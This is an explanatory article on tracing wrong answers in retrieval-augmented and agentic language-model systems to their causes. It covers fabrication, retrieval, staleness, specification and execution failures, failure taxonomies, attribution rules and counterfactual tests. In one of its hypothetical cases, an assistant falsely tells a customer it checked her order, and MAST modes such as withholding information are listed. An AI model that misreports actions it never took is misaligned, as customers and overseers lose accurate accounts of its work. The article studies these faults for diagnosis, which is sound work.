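# How to tell fabrication from retrieval, staleness, instruction and execution failures in language-model systems

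## One wrong answer, five possible causes

A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Before offering a model to customers, businesses usually add other software, such as a search component that finds documents and tools that read or change records, and standing instructions about how the model should answer. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the model or in any of these added parts. Failure attribution means assigning a known failure to a component, a step or a cause. Engineers need it because each cause requires a different repair, and they often can't identify the cause from the wrong answer alone.

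A hypothetical online shop accepts returns of full-price goods for 30 days and of sale goods for 14. A customer who bought a jacket in the sale asks the shop's assistant how long she has to return it, and the assistant says 30 days. This wrong answer could have at least five causes.

- (a) The shop had never loaded a returns policy into the assistant's document collection. With no policy text in its input, the model made up the figure.
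- (b) The collection held both returns pages. The search component fetched the page on full-price goods and missed the page on sale goods.
- (c) The search component fetched the sale policy, but in last year's version, when sale goods also had a 30-day window.
- (d) The shop had instructed the model to state the standard return window whenever a customer asked about returns. The standard window is 30 days, and the model stated it.
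- (e) The assistant had to look up the order before answering, to see whether the jacket came from the sale. It never ran the lookup, gave the full-price window, and told the customer it had checked her order.

| History and cause | Repair it needs | A repair that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fabrication | Load the policy, and instruct the model to decline when it has no text to answer from | Tuning the search, which has nothing to find |
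| (b) Retrieval failure | Make the search bring up the sale page for sale goods | Instructing the model to stick to the supplied text, which it already did |
| (c) Staleness | Remove last year's page or mark it as expired | Ranking pages better by relevance, since the old page is on exactly the right subject |
| (d) Specification failure | Rewrite the instruction to ask for the window that applies to the item | Switching to a model that follows instructions more closely |
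| (e) Missing execution step | Block the answer until the order lookup has succeeded | Rewriting the policy pages, which were correct |

### How the system assembles an answer

The search in this example is part of a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a retriever fetches text and a language model, the generator, answers from it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind companies run. Before anyone asks a question, the pipeline splits each document into passages, or chunks, uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, and stores the results in an index. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the retriever returns the chunks whose lists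 are closest to the question's. Another language model, the reranker, compares those chunks with the question and reorders them. The generator then receives the top few, along with the question and the operator's instructions, and writes the answer.

The system can lose the needed text at several points. One question from Leung and colleagues was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the retriever scored it low and the generator never received it. The retriever could miss the shop's sale policy for the same reason. If the splitter separates the heading "Sale items" from the line below it, the chunk with the 14-day window no longer mentions sales.

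Leung and colleagues sort such errors into 16 types across chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. Missed retrieval, fabricated content, and reliance on training knowledge when the documents should have settled the matter are separate types with separate remedies. They deliberately leave out faults in the documents themselves, so their scheme doesn't cover an error caused by last year's sale page.

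The order lookup in history (e) involves an agent, a system in which the model chooses actions, often over many turns, rather than simply answering. The model cannot open the order database itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run.

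Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may end by telling the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The shop assistant's statement that it checked the order is also only text the model generated. A real lookup would have left a tool call and a result in the trace.

### Where each cause begins and ends

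Fabrication is content that the model produced without support in its input, its tool results or the facts. Missing text makes fabrication more likely but not inevitable. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer all 147 times, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction. So the empty document collection only partly explains history (a). The model also made up the missing content, and which of the two counts as the cause depends on how one defines a cause. Better models still fabricate. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 hallucinated factual claims slightly more than Opus 4.8 did, despite being more accurate overall.

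In a retrieval failure, the needed text exists in the collection but does not reach the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an insurer's assistant that wrongly tells an officer that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a household water heater). The splitter may have broken up the exclusion clause, the ranker may have placed it too low, or an access filter may have withheld it. In each case the model answered faithfully from incomplete text, and the people who maintain the documents and the search are responsible for the fix. If the model received the clause and contradicted it, the fix falls to the people responsible for the model and its prompt.

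Information is stale when it was once correct but no longer is. In context staleness, the old information is in the supplied text, as in history (c). *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that approves a vendor under a risk threshold the company had already revised. The archived policy was relevant and in the same index as the current one, so a search by relevance would not exclude it.

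Not everyone treats staleness as a separate cause. *Hallucination Is Not a Root Cause*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, counts a stale knowledge base among the sources of retrieval failure. Its test for retrieval failure is to insert the correct document by hand and see whether the error disappears. The error would disappear in both (b) and (c), so the engineer still wouldn't know whether to fix the search or remove outdated documents.

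Parametric staleness means that what the model learned in training is out of date. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists outdated training data among the causes of hallucination. Suppose the model's training data included last year's sale page, and the model, with no policy text in its input, reproduced the old figure of 30 days. The answer would look exactly like the fabrication in history (a). But the figure was once true, and deleting the old page from the shop's collection would not remove the figure from the model.

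A specification failure occurs when the instructions omit or misstate what the user needs. It is easy to miss because the system may appear to have succeeded. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared the same agents on fully specified tasks and on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. An unclear goal reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to ask for clarification. An unclear constraint reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, as agents mostly finished the work but broke the constraint.

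History (d) is a literal compliance failure, a kind of specification failure in which the output follows the words of the instructions but defeats their purpose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists misinterpreted instructions with "technically compliant but harmful outcomes" among agent failures. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a milder example. When a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 model as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly, and presents this as an improvement. It probably is one for operators whose prompts are right, but the shop's prompt was wrong, and the model passed the mistake on to the customer by following it literally.

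An instruction-following error is a different fault, in which the output breaks a clearly given instruction. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines a run as containing this error if at least one final output does not satisfy at least one instruction. Had the shop written "for sale goods, give the sale window" and the model still answered 30 days, a model that follows instructions more reliably would have been a sensible fix, but in history (d) it would only give the wrong answer more consistently.

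Whether a wrong answer is an instruction failure depends on what the instruction made clear. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) therefore adjudicates apparent violations, counting one only if the visible instruction clearly states or directly entails the requirement. It excludes cases that rest on an underspecified instruction from its failure counts.

A missing execution step is a required action, such as a lookup or a file change, that did not run or did not succeed. History (e) also contains an overclaim, which is an agent's report of an action or result that its own records do not support. These are separate faults. Fixing only the overclaim would remove the false assurance that someone had checked, but the customer would still be told 30 days.

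### Why "hallucination" names a symptom

People commonly call a wrong answer from any of these five causes a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it had the narrower meaning of a translation unrelated to the source text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations in summaries, which misrepresent information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information the document does not support. The study's annotators found at least one kind in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries of 500 news articles.

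"Hallucination" in this sense meant a departure from the source, so an addition could count even if it was true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the source article never gave the year.

Later work classified hallucinations differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the input or the user's instructions. Under this scheme, a model that writes a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence is hallucinating, even if every word is true. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark redefined the older term "extrinsic hallucinations" to mean responses unsupported by the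 knowledge the model should have encountered in training.

These divisions do not group the shop's histories by the repair each one needs. In both (b) and (c), the answer is faithful to the supplied page but false about the shop's current policy, so both get the same label, even though one needs better search and the other needs a page removed. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. The objection seems right, because each label compares the output with some reference and does not identify how the output was produced.

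In the tianpan.co post, one engineer argues, without data, that saying "the model hallucinated" is like writing "unknown error" in a software log. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, similarly says that people often blame the model for answers that arose from stale context, weak checks on retrieval or missing policy constraints.

Liu and colleagues would keep the word "hallucination" but define it more strictly. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when someone asks a model where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination, while one who studies open-ended question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore require an evaluator to state what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources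 conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

This makes measurements easier to compare, and Liu and colleagues also distinguish false beliefs about the world from poor plans and ignored goals. But if the shop takes its current policy as the standard, "30 days" is a false claim in all five histories, so all five count as hallucinations under the definition.

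### Detecting an error and finding its cause

Anyone with the answer and the current policy can detect the shop's error, but finding its cause requires evidence about what happened before the answer. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a rule based on two scores from the trace. Context recall measures whether the retrieved chunks contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether those chunks support the answer. Low recall suggests a retrieval failure, while adequate recall with low faithfulness suggests a generation failure. If both are adequate, the reference answer or the judge is probably wrong, and a person should check them.

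The rule identified the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers. The simulation mostly tests the rule's logic, because in a live system the scores are estimates from a judge model that makes its own errors. The rule also distinguishes only two causes. Last year's sale page does not contain the 14-day window, so history (c) would score low on recall and go to the search team.

Evaluators can detect a real difference in scores and still attribute it to the wrong cause. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from Buleandra, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team. A newer model scored better than its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. The newer model tended to add a clause limiting how many rows a query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test's harness. Once Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement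 disappeared.

Sometimes the error is in the grading, not the system's answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The evaluator METR also found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it to pass, which penalised models for following instructions. The shop could make a similar mistake by using last year's answer key, which would mark the correct reply, 14 days, as wrong.

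## How failures are classified and what counts as the cause

Two engineers can read the same trace of the shop's wrong answer, agree on everything that happened, and still name different causes. They may be using different lists of possible causes. Or the trace may contain several faults, and the engineers may have different rules for choosing which to blame.

### Categories drawn from reading failures by hand

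Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew an early list from three RAG systems. One helped PhD students review papers, one tutored students on a university unit, and one answered 1,000 biomedical questions using GPT-4. For the biomedical system, they read every answer that an automated grader had marked wrong and a sample of those it had passed. Their seven failure points roughly follow the order of the pipeline:

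1. Missing Content: the documents do not contain the answer, and the system may give one anyway.
2. Missed the Top Ranked Documents: the right document ranks too low for the retriever to return it.
3. Not in Context: the retriever returns the document, but a later step that trims the results drops it.
4. Not Extracted: the model receives the answer but fails to pick it out, typically because the text is noisy or contradictory.
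5. Wrong Format: the model ignores an instruction to give, say, a table.
6. Incorrect Specificity: the answer is too general or too detailed for the user's need.
7. Incomplete: the answer omits information the model had in front of it.

The first three are useful for diagnosis because an engineer can check each at a known place in the pipeline. (Leung and colleagues' 16 error types divide the same pipeline more finely.) But last year's sale page would pass all seven checks, because it was in the collection, ranked well, and reached the model, which extracted the figure correctly.

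In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Their scheme, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories, and they applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

- **System design:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
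- **Misalignment between agents:** resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- **Verification:** stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking wrongly.

Cemri and colleagues report that three annotators, after revising the definitions, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people who have worked out the definitions together can apply them consistently, but 15 traces is a small sample, and annotators can agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause.

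Several later works treat such labels as descriptions of symptoms. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis, classes MAST as organising observed patterns without adding explanations beyond the data. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses four categories of its own for multi-agent failures and tells annotators to treat them as observable symptoms. Annotators mark every category the trace supports, then choose as primary the one that best guides a repair. The primary category need not be the only root cause.

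*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer and split its "step repetition" mode into two, one for an agent that fails to replan and one for an agent that ignores feedback. Both faults might produce identical repeated clicks, but they need different repairs. Cemri and colleagues also acknowledge three possible causes of disobeyed specifications.

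One fault can also receive two labels. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports an example from TRAIL, a set of traces that experts annotated using a hand-made list of errors. A model had skipped a planned search and answered from its own knowledge. The annotators labeled this both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", citing the same evidence, so a count of failures by category would include it twice.

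A second criticism is that MAST leaves out many types of failure. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures from public GitHub discussions and 397 from research papers into 65 types. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers belong to types with no MAST counterpart. Faults in an external tool or API were the most common type on GitHub, making up 26.3% of the failures there, and none of MAST's 14 modes describes them.

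The exact shares are uncertain. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Their mapping had implied 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. They also found that MAST, which Cemri and colleagues designed for coordination between agents, makes finer distinctions in that area than their own scheme does.

Even among multi-agent systems, MAST's failure modes don't always apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private records and serve different people. Some of their failures, such as a useful capability that no other agent discovers, have no MAST equivalent. MAST's lost conversation history requires a shared process, so it does not arise when each agent holds its own context.

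Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom created MAST, argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that any list of failures fixed in advance has a structural limit. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a list of failure codes from one system's traces. Across six domains, pairs of lists shared an average of only 14% of their combined codes. On TRAIL, AdaMAST's codes matched the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for TRAIL's own categories.

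A fixed list can still be nearly as useful. When a coding agent used failure codes to review its own work, it solved 70% of a small set of programming tasks with AdaMAST's codes and 68% with MAST's fixed list. AdaMAST's main advantage for diagnosis may be that it groups codes by what needs repair: the software around the agents, an agent's role, or the knowledge the task requires.

The table compares three of these schemes on the shop's five causes. Li and colleagues also label each failure by responsibility, using "Agentic" for avoidable agent behaviour, "Non-Agentic" for external conditions, and "Mixed" when both contribute or the evidence is unclear. The last column applies these labels to the five causes.

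| Cause | Barnett and colleagues | Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Li and colleagues (responsibility label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Merged with an empty collection, under Missing Content | Left out; they set hallucination aside | Agentic; an invented tool input counts as Tool Misuse |
| Retrieval failure | Named at two points in the pipeline | Left out; the nearest modes concern messages between agents | Agentic if the agent wrote a bad query, Non-Agentic if the search service failed |
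| Staleness | Left out | Left out | Non-Agentic if an outside page is old, so merged with other external faults |
| Specification failure | Partly named, under Incorrect Specificity | Unclear instructions only, under failing to ask for clarification | Non-Agentic if the agent correctly followed a bad instruction |
| Missing execution step | Left out | Named for skipped checks and early stopping | Agentic if the agent never made the call, Non-Agentic if the tool was down |

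Staleness is covered worst, because none of the three distinguishes an old page from other faults. The responsibility labels narrow down who should make the repair, but an engineer who learns only that a fault is "Non-Agentic" still has to find out whether to replace a page, rewrite a prompt or restart a server.

### Rules for choosing among several faults

A failed run often contains more than one fault. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows for several errors in each failed debate between agents, and labels the same behaviour differently depending on its effect. For example, if agents drift away from an answer, that may be a failure to reach a stable decision or to preserve a correction. An engineer who wants a single cause needs a rule for choosing it.

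Suppose the shop adds a second agent to check each draft against the live policy before the customer sees it. At step 1 the retriever fetches last year's page. At step 2 the model drafts "30 days". At step 3 the checking agent approves the draft, and at step 4 the system sends it. Let $\tau$ be the whole run, and let $Y(\tau)$ be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

**The earliest faulty stage.** Li and colleagues assign a failure to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entering, or, without such evidence, to the stage where it first becomes visible. If $D_t=1$ means that a defect entered at stage $t$, the rule selects

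$$t_{\text{stage}}=\min\{t: D_t=1\}.$$

Here step 1 counts as the cause, and the engineer doesn't have to show that repairing it would have changed the outcome. When a second annotator labeled failures without seeing the original labels, agreement on the stage (kappa) was 0.69 for failures from GitHub and 0.61 for those from papers.

**The earliest error whose correction reverses the outcome.** Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with step $t$ corrected. Then

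$$\Delta_t(\tau)=1 \text{ if } Y(\tau)=0 \text{ and } Y(\tau^{(t)})=1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}; \qquad t_{\text{dec}}=\min\{t:\Delta_t(\tau)=1\}.$$

In the shop's run, correcting step 1 would have produced the right answer. So would correcting step 3, because a proper check would have caught the error. Both steps are decisive, and the rule selects step 1 because it came first.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues specify that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would make the first mistake in every run decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it and everything after it leaves no mistakes. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the definition without that guarantee.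 They correct one step and let the rest of the run unfold. This version seems better because a harmless mistake then usually doesn't count as decisive.

In practice, people have mostly judged what a correction would do without rerunning the system. Zhang and colleagues built their Who&When benchmark from 184 failure logs, which three experts labelled this way. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion. Liao and colleagues, who use a language model as the judge, add tie-breaking rules for runs in which several corrections appear to work. One rule distinguishes the agent that wrote a faulty plan from the agent that carried it out.

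**The earliest point at which failure became inevitable.** Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead ask when the run could no longer be saved. Let $\tau_{\le t}$ be the run up to step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})$ the set of ways it could feasibly continue. With $\oplus$ joining the two parts, the rule selects

$$t_{\text{inev}}=\min\{t: Y(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=0 \text{ for every } \tau'\in\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le t})\}.$$

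The checking agent could still have caught the old figure after steps 1 and 2, but no later step could have caught it once the agent approved the draft. The rule therefore selects step 3, although the decisive-error rule selects step 1 in the same run.

This definition is hard to apply strictly to language models. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so it nearly always has some small chance of correcting its mistake, and failure becomes inevitable only near the end of a run. A usable version would need a threshold, such as the point where the chance of success falls below 5%.

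**The verifier who missed a recoverable mistake.** Chen and colleagues add that when a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and fails to, the blame falls on that agent. If the mistake occurred at step $m$ and the responsible checker acted at a later step $v$, the rule selects

$$t_{\text{ver}}=v \text{ if some } \tau'\in\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le v-1}) \text{ gives } Y=1 \text{ and no } \tau'\in\mathcal{C}(\tau_{\le v}) \text{ does}.$$

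They present this as part of the inevitability rule, and both select step 3 in the shop's run. But their formula for inevitability has no term for responsibility. If the agent at step 3 were responsible only for formatting replies but could have noticed the old date, it would still be to blame under the formula, although under the written rule a later agent is to blame only if checking was its job.

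The shop replaces its old page under the decisive-error rule and repairs its checker under the inevitability rule. Replacing the page prevents this error, while a working checker might also catch the next one. A team that records only one of the two steps will probably make only one of the repairs.

### Dividing blame between two defects

All four rules end by naming a single step. An invented case shows what that can hide. The shop's returns page went out of date in January. In March the shop added an instruction telling the model to trust the returns page even if something about it looks wrong. There is no checking agent. The shop measures how often the assistant answers correctly with each combination of repairs:

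- with neither repaired, 0;
- with only the page repaired, 1;
- with only the instruction repaired, 0.4, because the model sometimes notices the old date and looks up the live policy;
- with both repaired, 1.

The earliest-stage rule assigns all the blame to the page, because the page went wrong first. If the shop had written the instruction in December, the rule would assign all the blame to the instruction instead, even though every success rate would be the same.

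Repairing the page always rescues the run, so the page qualifies under the decisive-error rule. The rule gives inconsistent results for the instruction, because repairing it rescues four runs in ten and whether it qualifies depends on which rerun the engineer happens to see.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players in a game, gives each defect a share. The method makes the repairs one at a time, in every possible sequence, records how much each repair adds when its turn comes, and averages the results. For a set $N$ of $n$ defects, with $v(S)$ the success rate after repairing the defects in $S$, the share of defect $i$ is

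$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

With two defects there are only two sequences:

| Sequence | Gain from repairing the page | Gain from repairing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Page first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Instruction first | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The shares add up to 1, the full gain from making both repairs. They do not depend on which defect came first, and they include the instruction's contribution.

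The shop can't decide what to do from them alone, though. Once it has replaced the page, rewriting the instruction brings no further improvement on this question, despite the 0.2. But the instruction will do the same damage whenever another page goes out of date, and the calculation omits that risk because the shop measured only one question.

Suppose instead that either defect alone is enough to ruin every answer, so success stays at 0 until the shop repairs both. Each defect's Shapley share is then 0.5. But if an engineer corrects only one and lets the run continue, the run still fails, so neither defect is decisive and the rule identifies no cause.

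Computing exact Shapley shares requires testing every combination of repairs, with enough runs of each to estimate a success rate. That means four combinations for two defects and 1,024 for ten. The shares also depend on which defects the engineer thought to include.

### When experts disagree about the cause

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) examines whether experts pick out the same faults. It introduces MP-Bench, a set of 289 logs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems working on general assistant tasks. After interviews and a trial, the researchers hired three annotators with at least five years' experience in AI. Each annotator independently read every log and marked each step as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they wrote down why it failed and what the agent should have done. This took the three of them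 about 346 hours in total.

All three annotators marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked as a failure. Two marked another 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of annotators reached about 60%.

In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas about what the agents should have done. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so counts an early coding step as a mistake, while another considers it a reasonable way to start. On this view, a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark reasonable diagnoses as wrong.

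The example is persuasive, but the 56.1% overstates how much experts disagree about causes. Annotators had to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same failure, but did not have to identify which error decided the outcome. Two annotators could agree on the decisive error and still differ on a dozen minor steps because one read more closely or was stricter about what counts as incorrect.

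Chen and colleagues did ask their annotators for a single step, under a stated rule. Some of the logs came from the same two agent systems and the same sources of tasks. Before any discussion, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a clear rule probably removes some of the disagreement.

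Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. In and colleagues compare different annotators' labels but don't check whether each annotator is consistent over time. Having each annotator label the same logs again some weeks later would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. Other disagreements, like the one over whether to search or code first, are about what the system's designers wanted. Reading the log more carefully won't resolve those, but a clearer specification might.

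Sometimes both experts are right. If one blames the shop's old page and the other blames the checking agent, correcting either would have prevented the wrong answer. Forcing them to agree on one cause would discard a correct diagnosis, which is a good reason to keep every annotator's explanation, as MP-Bench does.

In and colleagues also rank steps by how many annotators marked them, and suggest that developers usually give lower priority to steps that only some of them marked. This advice is harder to defend, because three people may all notice an obvious mistake that made no difference, while only one spots the subtle error that ruined the run. The number of votes measures how visible a fault is, and an engineer would still have to correct each marked step and rerun the system to learn which ones changed the outcome.

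The ranking also affects what MP-Bench can show about automated diagnosis. For each log, In and colleagues ran language models three times, ranked the steps by how often the models blamed them, and compared that ranking with the annotators'. On logs from the hand-built system, the best model scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match, and random guessing scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier findings of near-random performance came from benchmarks that accept a single answer. But they also changed the task from naming one decisive step to ranking many faulty ones, so a higher score does not show that the models are better at finding the decisive step.

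## Tests that separate the retriever from the model

An engineer can often correct a retrieval error and see how the answer changes, whereas an expert reading a log has to imagine the effect. The retrieved text is a separate part of the model's input, so the engineer can remove or replace it and ask the question again with everything else unchanged.

### Asking again with different text

The basic test is to ask the model the same question three times, once with no text, once with the text the retriever supplied, and once with text that contains the answer. If the deployed system got the question wrong, the results can follow four patterns.

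| No text | Retrieved text | Right text | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The supplied text was at fault: the search missed the right page, or the collection had no current one |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model knew the answer, and the retrieved text led it away |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The fault lies elsewhere, in the model, its instructions or a skipped step |
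| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Adding any text does harm, or the instruction that comes with the text does |

Giving the shop's assistant the current sale page would correct the answer in histories (a), (b) and (c). In (d) the assistant would still say 30 days, because its instructions are to give the standard window. It would probably say the same in (e), because without the order lookup it has no record that the jacket came from the sale. So the test only divides the five causes into two groups.

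An instruction to answer only from the supplied passages makes no sense when there are none, so researchers usually reword it for the test without passages. Some of the difference in answers with and without passages may therefore come from the wording of the instruction. Answers also vary from run to run, so each condition needs several runs.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, ran this test on four small open models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. The main results cover 756 questions whose answers appeared somewhere in a sample of 500,000 Wikipedia passages. The no-text run showed which answers each model already knew. On questions it did not know, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 8.0% correctly with the retriever's passages, and only 14.6% when the top passage contained the answer. On questions it had answered correctly from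 memory, the same model was right only 58.4% of the time when given a top passage that contained the answer.

Pandey used automated rules to sort the 2,588 failures in which the model had the right passage into six kinds. The most common was irrelevant generation, where the answer has no meaningful overlap with the passage. One model, asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, replied that it is "a large body of water". Irrelevant generation made up 61% of the largest model's failures and 100% of the smallest's. Another 24% of the largest model's failures were refusals. The other kinds include naming the wrong person from the passage (Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*), partial matches, and correct answers that were too wordy for the grader. The grader accepted only exact matches, so it rejected a full sentence that named Canberra as Australia's capital. Counting partial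 and wordy answers as correct would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use text, not by how well the search works, but some of the failures behind that conclusion come from the passages. Pandey counted a passage as right if it contained the answer string, and a passage can mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. About half the questions also came from HotpotQA, whose questions usually need facts from more than one passage, and the test guaranteed only one. However, Pandey found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by no more than a point, so stray mentions of the answer probably don't explain all the failures.

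In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered 53% to 73% of questions correctly when given passages that annotators had marked as supporting the answer. This is very different from Pandey's figure, but Setiawan's questions were easier and the prompts differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of better passages alone. Still, it makes Pandey's conclusion look too strong.

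In newer models the swap can reveal a different fault. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested whether models would endorse outdated claims about sport. When gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a search menu, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times out of 50. It never did so when the same page was already in the prompt. In all 14 failures the model had opened no page, so the cause was a missing execution step, which an engineer with only the two totals could mistake for a search fault.

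*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) diagnoses wrong answers partly by whether the agent read any of the evidence it had retrieved. For agents that read none, it proposes a software check that blocks an answer until the agent has read something, much like the block on unverified answers that would repair history (e).

Agents also make the swap harder to interpret. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) notes that changing an early search result can change what the agent searches for later. If the new run succeeds, the engineer knows that the replacement helped, but the fact that mattered may have come from a later search.

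Engineers can swap whole components as well as text. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) combined three retrievers, two rerankers and two generators into 12 systems that answered 1,039 questions from Korean citizens about tax and finance law. Better reranking was associated with better answers, but better retrieval with worse ones. One possible reason is that they scored each retriever on its top 200 documents but gave the generator only 20, so a retriever could score higher by finding relevant law that never reached the generator. Kim and Lee set out to find the origin of each hallucination, but an association across many answers can't show what caused a particular one.

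### Judging whether the text was enough

Pandey's result depended heavily on what counted as the right text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define sufficient text without relying on string matching. Text is sufficient for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

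A judge can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, written instructions and one worked example, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A check for whether the text contained the correct answer as a string matched the labels on 81%. Of the texts that passed the string check, 13% were insufficient, which gives some idea of how often a test like Pandey's might supply a "right" passage that does not answer the question.

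Joren and colleagues then used the judge to divide several models' errors. When given sufficient text, the larger models answered most questions correctly, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Better retrieval could not have prevented those errors. People make such errors too. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and agents on questions about document collections. People failed to find the right document 2.2% of the time and failed to understand what they had found 9.4% of the time.

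When the text was insufficient to answer the question, the models gave more wrong answers and declined more often, but the leading ones were still right 35% to 62% of the time. They sometimes remembered the answer, supplied one missing fact from memory, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the judge had mislabelled the text as insufficient.

A wrong answer from insufficient text usually involves two faults. The search did not return enough information, and the model answered instead of declining. Retrieval may make the second fault more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it.

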